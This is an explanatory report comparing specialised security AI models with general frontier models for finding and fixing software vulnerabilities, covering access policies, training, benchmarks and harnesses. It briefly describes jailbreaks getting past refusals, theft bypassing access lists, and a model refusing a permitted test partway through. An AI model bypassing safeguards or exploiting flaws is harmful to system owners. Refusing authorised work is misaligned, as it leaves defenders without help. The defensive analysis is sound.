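# Specialised defensive AI models versus general models in cybersecurity

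## What a defensive specialist is and what the strategy is for

Specialised defensive AI models are trained or adapted by a developer to help people find and repair security flaws in software. General models can do a wide range of tasks, including security work, and the most capable ones at any given time are called frontier models. Both kinds can read a large program and find vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its configuration that let someone do what they should not be able to do, such as read another customer's records or take over a machine.

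Finding vulnerabilities is dual-use work, because someone who knows where a flaw is can either fix it or exploit it. In 2026 the large AI developers began to restrict access to this ability. In April, Anthropic gave its strongest model at the time to a chosen group of organisations. By Riley's count (*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, 2026), OpenAI released four models built for security work during the year, and it at first offered the latest only to a select group of approved customers. One proposed strategy would make this approach a general rule by giving defenders narrow models built for security and keeping the strongest general models restricted. The proposal combines two choices that are easy to confuse, how specialised the model is and how few users have access to it.

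### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Tidegate is an invented program that water utilities use to collect readings from their pumps. Each message from a pump starts with a number giving the message's length, and Tidegate sets aside that much memory before copying the message in. It doesn't check that the number is correct, so a message longer than its stated length overwrites neighbouring memory.

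The first step is discovery, which is useful to both defenders and attackers. A person, or an AI model working through the code, notices the missing check. Until Tidegate's maintainers hear of it, the flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about and so haven't fixed. It can stay one for years if the finder doesn't report it. The US National Security Agency used a tool called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows from at least 2012, and Microsoft didn't fix the flaw until 2017.

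Next the finder writes a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the vulnerability is real. For Tidegate, this might be a single malformed message that crashes a test copy. Maintainers want one because reproducing the crash shows them that the report deserves their time. Attackers can learn from it too, though crashing a pump monitor is rarely their goal.

An exploit is code or a series of steps that uses the vulnerability to gain something, in this case control of the utility's server. Its writer has to arrange the spilled data so that the server runs the intruder's instructions, and has to get round the protections in modern systems. Attackers depend on exploits, and some defenders need them too. Penetration testers use them to attack organisations that pay for the test, and maintainers use them to decide whether a flaw is serious enough to interrupt other work.

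The maintainers then write a patch that adds the missing check, test that it breaks nothing and publish the new version. The patch helps defenders, but an attacker can compare the new code with the old to find where the flaw was.

The last step is installation, which helps only defenders. Until a utility installs the patch, it is no safer than before. Installation is also slow. Administrators test patches first because a patch can itself do damage, and Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) give the example in *Beyond Glasswing* of the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted airports in 2024. Hospitals and utilities also have to run around the clock, and Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt write in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that patching every vulnerability is disruptive and often unnecessary for them.

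*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a real case that followed the same path. OpenAI's researchers used a security model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to find a flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. V8's compiler skipped a safety check when it converted certain values to whole numbers, which could produce an unexpectedly large number. If a program used that number to look up an item in a list, an attacker could read or overwrite memory belonging to something else. The model also found a second flaw that allowed an escape from the enclosure meant to contain such damage. The researchers confirmed the findings and reported them to Google, which fixed the flaw and catalogued it as CVE-2026-15903. An attacker with the same model could have done much the same work up to the point of reporting the findings.

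### Four things called a specialist

People use the word "specialist" for at least four different things, and a claim that holds for one may fail for another.

A small specialist is a model that is much smaller than a frontier model and has been trained further on security material. It is cheap to run, and an organisation can often run it on its own machines.

A security version is a variant of a developer's general model (its parent) that has been trained further for security work. The changes this training makes vary considerably. According to Popa and Flynn (2026) in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, Google fine-tuned that model to find, validate and patch vulnerabilities more effectively than its parent. With GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI mainly aimed to make the model more permissive, so that it refuses fewer security requests, and did not intend a large gain in skill. According to OpenAI's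 *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company emphasised restraint, training the model to stay within its authorised scope, which is the set of systems a security tester may access and actions they may take.

A developer can also make a defensive model by removing attack skill from a general one, for instance by leaving material on attacks out of its training. Such a model has no special training in defence, and it counts as defensive because it lacks attack skill.

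In the fourth case, the developer leaves a general model unchanged and puts it inside a security harness, which is software that gives the model tools, a procedure and checks on its results. Google's CodeMender, for example, is a harness that finds and repairs vulnerabilities, and Google offers customers CodeMender's basic functions with the same Gemini models that anyone can buy.

These kinds can be combined, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes to a result. For example, users access Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber through the CodeMender harness, and Google tested the two together on CyberGym, a benchmark of hundreds of real software vulnerabilities. CodeMender could call the model up to five times before producing one final report, so the score reflects both the model and the harness.

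Even the trade press confuses specialised and general models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI* describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the most talked-about security model of spring 2026, as fine-tuned for detecting vulnerabilities. Anthropic's own *Project Glasswing* describes Claude Mythos Preview as a general-purpose frontier model. The confusion may have arisen because only a select group used the model.

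### Narrow capability and narrow access

A developer can narrow what a model is for without narrowing who may use it, and the reverse. All four combinations exist:

| | Open to the public | Limited to approved users |
|---|---|---|
| **General capability** | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model, with some security functions held back | Claude Mythos Preview, as Anthropic launched it in April 2026 |
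| **Capability aimed at security** | Foundation-Sec-8B, a small security model that Cisco released for anyone to download | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which Google offers to selected customers, agencies and partners |

The top-left cell needs qualifying because access can vary within a single model. OpenAI released Astra broadly but did not make all of its security capabilities equally accessible, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). For the bottom-right cell, Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber paired with the CodeMender harness. The training, the harness and the customer list could all affect outcomes, so if nobody misuses the model, the customer list alone might explain it.

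"Narrow" is also an imprecise term for the bottom row, because further training on security changes what a model is best at but does not by itself erase the parent model's knowledge of chemistry or contract law.

### The first full statement of the strategy

*Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report by Ee, Kraprayoon and others, coined the term "differential access" for the wider strategy of shaping access to AI with advanced security capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. The report criticised developers for looking mainly at how people might misuse a capability and seldom asking which defenders could use it. If developers withhold a model from everyone, attackers may still turn to open models just behind the frontier, steal a model or build their own. Defenders who have nothing comparable then fall behind, a condition the report called an "offensive overhang".

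They proposed three approaches, in rising order of strictness.

*Promote access* suits lower-risk capabilities. The developer releases the model openly or encourages defenders to use it by offering early access, discounts and technical help. Oversight is weak, so criminals benefit too.

*Manage access* suits the middle of the range and grants access in tiers. In the report's illustration, makers of operating systems and large security vendors would get a model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and independent researchers could use the model to write proof-of-concept exploits, but not to produce a detailed plan of attack on a stated target. Everyone else would get a version with its dual-use functions blocked. The drawbacks are paperwork, delay and a wider gap between rich defenders and poor ones.

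*Deny by default* is for extreme cases, such as a model that would give a poorly funded hacker the abilities of a state. Only a few defenders would get access. Others might still benefit, because the model's owner could run simulated attacks on a company's behalf and share the findings without giving it access to the model.

To choose among the three, a developer would first grade the model on a scale devised by the UK AI Security Institute, which runs from 0 (no security skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The model's overall grade is its highest in any area of security, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5. Under this rule, a specialist model would be treated less strictly only if it scored lower in its most dangerous area, however good it was at defence. The developer would then weigh each defender's ability to use the model safely and its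 importance to everyone else's security.

The idea of a narrow model for defenders appears in the same report under the name "cyber-tool provision". In place of the general model, the developer gives defenders a version whose usefulness stops at a particular set of security applications. The authors listed four ways to make one:

- distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce selected behaviour of a large one;
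- "unlearning" and related methods, which disrupt what the model has stored about unwanted subjects;
- refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests;
- filters, which screen what goes into the model and what comes out, and leave its abilities as they were.

They wanted such a model as a way to contain harm from other fields. Their example was a general model dangerous in both biology and computer security. A version confined to software engineering and security would not help someone plan a biological attack, but they said outright that it could still help a malicious user attack computers. Cyber-tool provision in its original form therefore offered no assurance of separating defence from attack within security.

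They also did not present the methods as ready. Refusal training and filters are open to jailbreaks, which are prompts users write to get around a model's restrictions. That made distillation and unlearning look more attractive, but the authors wanted further research on whether either could limit a model and still leave it useful for its narrow task.

A year later Ee and Kraprayoon came closer to describing a specialist for defence in the strict sense. They urged developers to favour capabilities that help defenders more than attackers, such as automated patching, sorting vulnerabilities by urgency, and keeping an inventory of an organisation's machines. These tasks belong to the last two steps of the Tidegate story. AI systems do some tasks better than others, and they thought developers "may be able to shape this intentionally", for example by training on data from these defensive tasks.

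### Misuse surface

A model's misuse surface, meaning the harm it makes possible, depends on what the model can do, which requests it will carry out, and who can use it.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives examples in which the second and third factors change while the first stays almost the same. It compares responses at three levels of access, each of which allows more requests and is open to fewer users. When asked for a working exploit of a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For vetted defenders, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. When asked to run the exploit against a live machine, the vetted defenders' model declined, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a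 smaller group, built the attack workflow and tried it on a local test service.

The gap in refusal rates can be very large. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the next in the series, completed 95.0% of the requests in OpenAI's internal test of advanced security tasks, while its parent completed 1.5%. On another OpenAI test, which covered finding and writing up vulnerabilities, the parent did better.

The factors can also depend on one another. For example, what GPT-6 Astra agrees to do can vary with who is asking, because OpenAI trained the model so that the company can make it refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk.

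These safeguards also fail in different ways. A jailbreak gets past refusals, while a stolen password or a stolen copy of the model gets around the list of approved users. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that reserving a capability for a few defenders makes it a high-value target. Neither a jailbreak nor a theft gives an attacker a skill that the model lacks, unless the thief can train it back in.

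Developers of defensive specialists can reduce a model's attack skill, make it refuse more requests, or limit who can use it through an application process. A security version often has more attack skill and refuses less, and its developer counts on restricted access to make up for this.

### The case for each kind of model

The first argument for specialists is cost. Data can flow through a large program along an enormous number of paths, and any of them may contain a flaw. Popa and Flynn argue that many cheap calls to a light model cover more of those paths than one call to an expensive model. With a fixed number of calls on V8, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber found 55 distinct confirmed issues, against 47 for its parent model and 36 for Anthropic's general model Claude Opus 4.6. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and they compare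 overreliance on models like Mythos to shooting down cheap drones with missiles worth millions. Developers can also train a specialist on data suited to its job. Google, for example, has a database of more than 700,000 open-source vulnerabilities and over ten years of results from its automated testing of open-source software. General models may refuse security tasks, and Google left newer rival models out of one comparison because their built-in safeguards made them do so. A truly narrow tool also does less harm outside its own field if it leaks.

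On the other side, Anthropic attributes the security skill of Mythos directly to its broader capability, since a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find and fix its flaws. Francis DeSouza, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, made a similar argument to an audience in April 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reported DeSouza as saying that people had once expected a separate frontier model for every field, but that the core model "started to get good across all domains", and that they should not expect a separate security version of Gemini. A colleague, Yinon Costica, added that defenders know far more about their own organisation than attackers do, and that a strong general model does better once it has that knowledge. OpenAI makes security versions of its models, but still recommended the general GPT-5.5 to most defenders as a starting point. Irregular, an outside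 security lab, later found GPT-6 Cyber and its parent model broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps, where Riley reports that the security version did better. Three months after DeSouza spoke, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a light model rather than the separate frontier model DeSouza had ruled out.

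## Small models trained for security work

Google runs Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber on its own computers and chooses who may use it. For most small security models, though, the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that hold what a model has learned), so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Developers usually start from an open general model rather than training one from scratch. They add security knowledge or skill in stages, and often skip some of the stages.

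### How developers make one

Developers of a small security model first choose a general model to build on. Cisco built Foundation-Sec-8B, which it released in April 2025, on Meta's Llama 3.1-8B. The "8B" stands for eight billion weights, few enough to run on a single graphics card. Most of the security model's abilities, including reading code and following an argument, come from the base model.

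In pretraining, a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge quantity of text, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions. Further pretraining continues this process on security text alone.

Finding enough security text to train on is hard. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes a crawler that gathered more than 4 TiB of web pages for Foundation-Sec-8B. Filtering by a list of about 800 security terms let through too many irrelevant pages, so the team trained a small classifier to judge relevance. They removed duplicates and personal information, and repeated good documents about attackers' techniques so that the model would see them more often. That left under 25 GiB of text, about 5.1 billion tokens, or 0.6% of what the crawler had collected. Some standard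 quality filters wrongly removed pages from the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, because entries full of code and abbreviations don't resemble good English.

A model that has only been pretrained can continue a text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Instruction tuning fixes this by training it on requests paired with good answers, and Cisco used it to make a second version, Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct. It takes less computation to start with a general model that already follows instructions and train only a small set of extra weights on top, a method called LoRA. CyberSecQwen-4B, a hackathon project, used this approach with one AMD chip and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. NeuronFeed's *CyberSecQwen-4B matches 8B cybersecurity model at half the size* describes the training data as public records that match vulnerabilities to types of weakness, plus synthetic questions and answers. The team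 removed training data that overlapped with the tests.

Reinforcement learning suits tasks where a program can check the answer. The model attempts the same task several times, and the program scores each attempt. If two of eight attempts name the right file, training makes the steps in those two more likely and the steps in the other six less likely. Cisco trained its newer Antares models this way. They receive a description of a type of weakness, explore a program's files with terminal commands, and earn a reward for naming the files that contain the flaw. The security firm Cantina, working with Yeta Labs, used the same method to train apex-flash-1 from a much larger open model. According to Le Fil IA's *Un modèle ouvert peut-il faire de la recherche en sécurité ?* (2026), its training set was 150 tasks drawn from 50 real vulnerabilities, most of them access-control errors.

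Distillation from a larger model can supply examples that people would take too long to write, though the small model also picks up the larger one's mistakes. Cisco made modest use of distillation to build its relevance filter. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite labelled 26,000 documents as related to security or not, and the small classifier learned from those labels.

### What the training changed

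Kassianik and colleagues compared Foundation-Sec-8B with its base model, a Llama model almost nine times larger, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. These models are all old now, so the scores are mainly useful for showing which abilities the extra pretraining improved.

| Test | Llama 3.1-8B (base) | Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1-70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a vulnerability to its type | 63.0% | 72.0% | 70.9% | 65.9% |
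| Threat-intelligence questions | 62.3% | 66.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% |
| Security knowledge (CyberMetric) | 84.8% | 84.8% | 91.8% | 88.9% |
| Security knowledge (SecBench) | 73.5% | 72.3% | 83.2% | 80.0% |

The small model made a large gain on only one test, which involved matching descriptions of vulnerabilities to their types in CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. It performed as well as the large Llama on that test. Training on 5 billion tokens of security text made no real difference to its scores on the two broader tests of security knowledge. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 2.4 points, which Kassianik and colleagues consider normal for this kind of training. None of these tests measured the model's ability to find flaws in code, and the team had not designed it for coding.

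In January 2026, Cisco added a version of its security model that reasons before it answers. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports that it performed about as well as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on a set of security tests. However, that general model was already more than a year old.

CyberSecQwen-4B followed in May, at half the size. The model card *CyberSecQwen-4B* lists two purposes, classifying vulnerabilities by type and answering threat-intelligence questions. The model scored 58.7% on the questions, against 50.0% for Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct. Cisco's older base model had scored 66.2% on questions from the same benchmark. Cisco gives base models five worked examples before the test questions and gives instruction-tuned models none. That difference in format may affect scores by more than the gap between the two specialists.

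Antares, which Cisco released in July 2026, moved closer to practical work on code by locating known vulnerabilities in a codebase. Cisco tested it on its own benchmark of 500 tasks, with a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses a flawed file or names a sound one. gmagazine reports a score of 0.209 for the version with one billion weights, 0.229 for GPT-5.5 and 0.186 for an open model with 753 billion weights. The small specialist came close to a frontier model, but neither did well. Each task also specifies the kind of weakness to look for, which a defender hunting zero-days wouldn't know.

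### Specialists against frontier models

Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, published in May. They tested six frontier models and two specialists, an Attack model and a Defense model. Their own firm, SuperIntel, makes both specialists, and they argue that security needs models like these. SuperIntel trained each from an open model with 80 billion weights, so they are small only compared with frontier models.

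In the first test, each model reviewed 150 functions written in C, Java or Python. It had to determine whether each function was vulnerable and, if so, identify the exact type of weakness. According to the paper, 78 functions had a flaw and 72 did not.

| Model | Flaws found, of 78 | False alarms, of 72 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense | 66 | 7 | 9.7% |
| Codex 5.3 | 64 | 11 | 15.3% |
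| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 | 20 | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 24 | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 | 26 | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 31 | 43.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 33 | 45.8% |

The frontier models' false-positive rates were 15–46%, which the abstract loosely rounds to 10–50%. The Defense model had the lowest rate and the highest overall accuracy. However, it beat Codex 5.3 by only four fewer false alarms and two more flaws found, which could easily be chance in a sample this small. Its lead over the other five is too large to dismiss as chance, but part of it comes from SuperIntel training the model to call a function sound whenever it was unsure, and four of the frontier models found more of the real flaws. Every model got the same instructions, so the study doesn't show how much asking the frontier models to be cautious would have lowered their false-positive rates.

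The Defense model also used fewer tokens per function, averaging 218, compared with 572 for Codex 5.3 and 3,961 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### What a false-positive rate means for a team

Suppose a team checks a program with 10,000 functions, 100 of them flawed. At the rates in the study, the Defense model would flag 85 of the flawed functions and about 960 of the 9,900 sound ones, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real. Codex 5.3 would find 82 flaws and raise about 1,510 false alarms, or one real flaw in about nineteen alarms. Gemini 3 Flash would find 90 flaws but raise about 4,540 false alarms, so reviewers would check around fifty alarms for each real flaw.

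If a person needs 15 minutes per alarm, reading the three lists would take roughly 260, 400 and 1,160 hours. The five extra flaws Gemini 3 Flash found would take the team about 900 more hours of reading.

The Defense model's alarms were right 90% of the time in the study, where more than half the functions had a flaw. In a program where only one function in a hundred has a flaw, the same model's alarms would be right about 8% of the time, because there are far more sound functions to raise false alarms about. Real programs are usually closer to the second case, so even the best specialist in the study would need a further step to separate real flaws from false alarms.

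### How much of the gain comes from the harness

The study's second test shows the effect of such additions. Dahiya and colleagues built five web applications, including a shop, a bank and a project management tool, with 118 known flaws between them. The models could use the applications but not see their source code. The main results all come from four set-ups of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

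With only a general instruction to look for vulnerabilities, the model found 17 of the 118 flaws. When the researchers added a controllable browser and a professional tool for intercepting web traffic, it found 36. With the same tools and a structured testing procedure, it found 83.

The procedure assigns a separate agent to each kind of flaw. For example, one agent checks whether a customer can read another's records. It logs in as two users and notes what the first can see. It then requests the first user's record while logged in as the second and compares the replies. It reports a flaw only if the second user receives the first user's data. A model without the procedure tends to lose track of which user it is logged in as, or to report a "potential" flaw without making the comparison.

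In the fourth set-up, the model planned the tests and wrote the inputs, but ordinary program code made the final decision. This version found 68 flaws without the extra tools and cost $3–5 per application, compared with $15–30 for the frontier-model approaches. Dahiya and colleagues report that it kept false alarms below 20%.

These totals come to 14%, 31%, 70% and 58% of the known flaws. The abstract gives lower figures for the first two set-ups, 4–8% without tools and 10–19% with them, and puts the structured procedure above 50%. The upper ends of those two ranges match the results for the shop and the project manager alone, where Claude Code found 4 of 53 flaws without tools and 10 with them. In both sets of figures, the structured procedure made the largest difference, and it used a general model. The abstract credits "domain-specialized agents", whose specialisation here is in the harness.

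The choice of model still mattered. Gemini 3.1 Pro, following the same procedure, found 48 flaws and raised 45 false alarms. On long runs it drifted from the procedure and began testing pages at random. SuperIntel's Attack model found about as many flaws as the general models, according to its makers. Its main advantage was that it kept going, while GPT-5.4 refused to continue partway through. The web tests are therefore good evidence that a structured procedure helps, but weak evidence that special training does.

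The test applications may also make the procedure look better than it is, because the same team built them, wrote the procedure and used them to generate training data for its specialist models. A procedure that covers the kinds of flaw the team planted may do worse on websites built by other people. The team did use its code-review method on real open-source projects and reported more than 100 zero-days to the maintainers, but the paper doesn't include the number of false alarms.

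Cantina's results allow a cleaner test of training because they compare apex-flash-1 with its own base model. On 60 tasks from 20 vulnerabilities that it had not trained on, apex-flash-1 solved 40, its base model solved 36 and Claude Opus 5 solved 43. These are the company's figures, and a gain of four tasks could be luck, especially since each vulnerability appears in three versions. The difference in cost is clearer. Le Fil IA puts the cost at about $2.38 for apex-flash-1, $4.56 for its base model and $74.68 for Claude Opus 5, which is 6 cents per solved task for apex-flash-1 and $1.74 for Claude Opus 5. Training seems to have nearly halved the cost of using the model and may have slightly improved its performance.

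### AISLE's small models

AISLE, which sells a system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities, makes the strongest public claim for specialisation. Its marketing page, *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*, cites IBM's CyberPal 2.0 as evidence. IBM's 20-billion-parameter specialist came first and its 4-billion-parameter version second, ahead of frontier models, at matching vulnerabilities and bug reports to types of weakness. Foundation-Sec-8B improved at the same kind of classification.

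AISLE's own experiments used small general models with no special security training, so they test what a specialised system can get out of an ordinary model, not the effect of training a model for security work.

The first experiment, reported in Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, was a response to Anthropic's launch of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Fort, who is AISLE's founder and chief scientist, took two flaws that Anthropic said Mythos had found and gave the relevant code to eight small or cheap models. The first flaw, in the FreeBSD operating system, is very similar to Tidegate's, in that the program copies data from a network message without checking that it fits. All eight models found it, including one that uses only 3.6 billion weights at a time. The second, in OpenBSD, depends on what happens when a counter passes its maximum and wraps round. One model worked out the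 whole flaw and another worked out part of it.

But Fort had done much of the searching for the models by giving them only the vulnerable function and explaining where its data came from. For the OpenBSD flaw, the prompt even included an instruction to consider wraparound. Fort acknowledged that the results were an upper bound on how well the models would do in an unaided scan.

A reader then gave the repaired FreeBSD function to one of the models, which still reported a flaw. Fort ran the same check three times on each of six models. Only one recognised the repaired code as safe in all three runs, and three wrongly reported a flaw every time. Most of the models had been good at flagging suspicious-looking code, which is much less useful than being able to tell flawed code from safe code.

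*Needles and haystacks* (Semgrep, 2026) removed the hints and had three frontier models and two open ones look for the same two flaws, with eight attempts each. Semgrep sells code-scanning tools, so it competes for some of the same customers. When the models had to search the whole file, no attempt produced a full description of either flaw. GPT-5.4 came closest on FreeBSD, identifying the right function and part of the mechanism in two of its eight attempts. Given only that function, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 managed this all eight times. Narrowing the search made more difference than switching between those two models. This fits AISLE's view that the system matters, but it also shows how much the original test had revealed to the models.

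A penetration tester who reviewed the dispute in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* concluded that AISLE's first experiment should not change anyone's estimate of Mythos. The tester also pointed out a conflict of interest, since Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer who cited AISLE's work when calling Mythos "marketing hype", apparently advises AISLE.

### The same idea without the hints

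AISLE's second experiment answered the main objection. Fort's *System Over Model* describes nano-analyzer, a simple scanner that puts every file in a program through three steps. First, a cheap model writes a briefing on the file that covers where outside data enters and which areas of memory have a fixed size. The scanner then uses the briefing to look for flaws. Finally, it checks each finding over several rounds, searching the rest of the code for evidence, and a last model call decides whether to keep the finding. The scanner is not given the location of any flaw, although Fort wrote the prompts with this family of memory errors in mind.

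Fort ran it on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, using OpenAI's smallest model at the time, GPT-5.4-nano. After ten hours it had kept hundreds of findings, many of them wrong. Fort's team reviewed the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, with help from coding assistants, and reported several real bugs. One was a memory error about 26 years old, and FreeBSD's security team was still assessing its severity. The AI calls cost less than $100 in total for this scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all related tests.

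In a separate check on the file containing the FreeBSD flaw from Anthropic's launch, GPT-5.4-nano detected the flaw in two of three runs and did not flag the repaired version in any of three. Fort reported that the simple scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 vulnerabilities that AISLE's full system had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. He also reported no success with the OpenBSD counter flaw.

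An independent researcher, clearbluejar, then repeated the work with models that run on a home computer. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with Google's Gemma 4 31B. The scan returned 30 findings. clearbluejar checked them all by hand and found one real defect, which wasn't the flaw from Anthropic's launch. In repeated scans of the file containing that flaw, Gemma caught it 17 times out of 17, so the first miss was bad luck, but the false alarms remained a problem.

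To fix this, clearbluejar added a step to the harness in which the same model had to trace each finding back to a point where an attacker could supply data, and reject it if no such point existed. This cut the 30 findings to five. The famous flaw was not among the 30, so clearbluejar fed it in separately, and it passed the new check in all five runs. The project cost about $12. The researcher sells a course on building this kind of pipeline, but has published the code and results.

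If an extra check worked equally well for the team with 10,000 functions, it would cut Gemini 3 Flash's false alarms from 4,540 to about 760, fewer than the specialist's 960 without the check. One small sample can't establish that the check would work equally well there, but it shows how a better harness could outweigh a large difference between models.

Others have had similar results with stronger general models. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that Niels Provos used a harness around Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to replicate findings from models like Mythos. Cisco, which has also worked on small specialist models, scanned 1.8 billion lines of code in its own products in eight weeks using a harness that combined several models, according to Axios' *Cisco revamps vulnerability disclosures for the AI era* (2026).

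### Did specialised systems beat the frontier?

AISLE also counts the vulnerabilities it finds in real software. FreeBSD published eight security advisories in April 2026. In *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, Fort attributes three to an Anthropic researcher using Claude and three to an AISLE researcher using AISLE's system. AISLE later stressed that it had found three FreeBSD flaws after Anthropic finished its scan. In curl, a program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor vulnerability, and Fort says AISLE then found six that Mythos had missed.

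The Firefox results favour Mythos, a general model. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* attributes 271 of them to Mythos. None of these counts controls for the time, money or human skill behind each search. A second search of the same code also has an advantage, because it only has to find something the first one missed.

AISLE has shown that modest models in a good harness can find real flaws that a frontier model overlooked, and at low cost, but not that such a system would beat a frontier model in an equally good harness. Fort has credited AISLE's results to both a great harness and cheaper models "purposefully finetuned for the task", and a count of vulnerabilities can't show how much each contributed. The April experiments, which used untuned models, suggest that the harness accounts for a good share of the results.

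### What small size buys

Privacy is probably the best reason to use a small specialist model. Schmidt, Kaiser and Spiekermann, in *Language Models in Cybersecurity*, examined seven common security tasks, from planning a secure design to responding to a break-in, and found that all seven could involve personal data. By their description of the work, six also involved secret information such as source code or unrepaired flaws. *CyberSecQwen-4B* (2026) gives the example of an analyst sorting through stolen passwords, who may not be allowed to send them to another company's computers. Some government and industrial networks have no internet connection, so any model they use has to run on site.

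These models need very different hardware. Someone outside Cisco has compressed the one-billion-weight Antares from 3.4 GB to 1.6 GB, according to *antares-1b-JQ4*, making it small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. SuperIntel's Defense model also runs on a single processor, but one made for data centres.

Small models cost less to run, so a team can scan its code more often. Defenders may have to rescan the same code repeatedly, as Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026) notes, and each scan with a large model is expensive. A team that can afford to scan every change may catch a flaw before release that an annual scan with a better model would find months later.

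### What it costs

Small models do worse when a task is long or the evidence is scattered. Antares struggles with large programs, vulnerabilities spread over several files, and flaws that involve data passing through many parts of the code, according to *Antares* (2026). Tidegate's missing check would be an easy case because the check is missing right where the copy happens. A small model would be more likely to miss the connection if one file read the message length and another used it without checking it. Four of the seven tasks that Schmidt and colleagues studied require large inputs.

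They also give figures for Qwen1.5, an older family of general models, that show the trade-off. The largest version scored 29.6% on a set of general tests and the smallest 9.1%, but the largest took 39 times as long and needed 17 times as much memory. Training a small model on one task can close such a gap in scores for that task, but it helps less with an unfamiliar programming language or odd file format that turns up during an investigation.

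Small models can fail unexpectedly at general skills. GPT-5.4-nano helped find a kernel bug that people had missed for decades, but Fort had to write a good deal of extra code because the model couldn't reliably put its answers in a standard format. A model's knowledge also goes out of date. Six of the seven tasks in the study by Schmidt and colleagues depend on current information, so a model trained on last year's vulnerabilities needs either new training or a harness that looks things up.

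### Published weights reach attackers too

A developer that publishes weights gives up control over who uses them. Anyone can download Foundation-Sec-8B, and Cantina released apex-flash-1 under a licence that allows almost any use. The same open base models can also be trained for offensive work. WhiteRabbitNeo, one of the first open security models, also came from the Llama 3.1 family, and its makers built it for that work without restrictions.

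Cisco was more cautious with Antares. It kept the most capable version, with three billion weights, for its own products. The two smaller ones were for users it had verified as defenders, Axios reports. Applicants fill in a form on the download page, Cisco's *Antares-350M*, and Cisco reviews the forms by hand. But its licence lets recipients pass the weights on, so this review can't control what happens to later copies. People outside the company already make and share their own versions, such as the compressed copy of the one-billion version.

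For now, small specialist models may be less useful to attackers than the better open general models. Risky Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June 2026 that those general models had come close enough to the frontier to be extremely useful for running attacks. Attackers can get harnesses just as easily. AISLE published nano-analyzer to help software maintainers find their own flaws cheaply, but attackers can run the same scan for the same price.

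## Security versions of frontier models compared with their parents

Cantina tested its specialist against the open model it started from, which isolates the effect of training better than a comparison with an unrelated frontier model. OpenAI's and Google's security versions can be tested against their parents in the same way, at or near the frontier. Any difference between a security version and its parent comes from the developer's later changes.

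Comparing a security model with its parent gives the clearest available evidence on specialisation, but a higher score doesn't necessarily show more skill in security. The extra training can also make a model refuse fewer requests or reason for longer, and either change can raise its score. Most of the scores also come from the developers, who are selling the models.

### What the benchmarks ask

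The benchmarks begin at different points between a flaw and a finished attack. Tidegate, the invented pump program, shows how much this matters.

CyberGym would give the model Tidegate's code and a short description of the missing length check. The model would then have to write a proof of concept, such as a message that crashes the program. SEC-bench Pro requires more searching, because the model has to find and demonstrate flaws in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox over a long stretch of work.

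ExploitGym also starts from a known vulnerability but requires a working exploit. OpenAI counts a success only when the model can run code of its own choosing on the target, so crashing Tidegate's server would not count. ExploitBench is a harder version of this task in Chrome's V8 engine, with more of the engine's protections on and less information for the model about the flaw. The standard setting allows 300 turns, and in each turn the model takes an action and sees the result.

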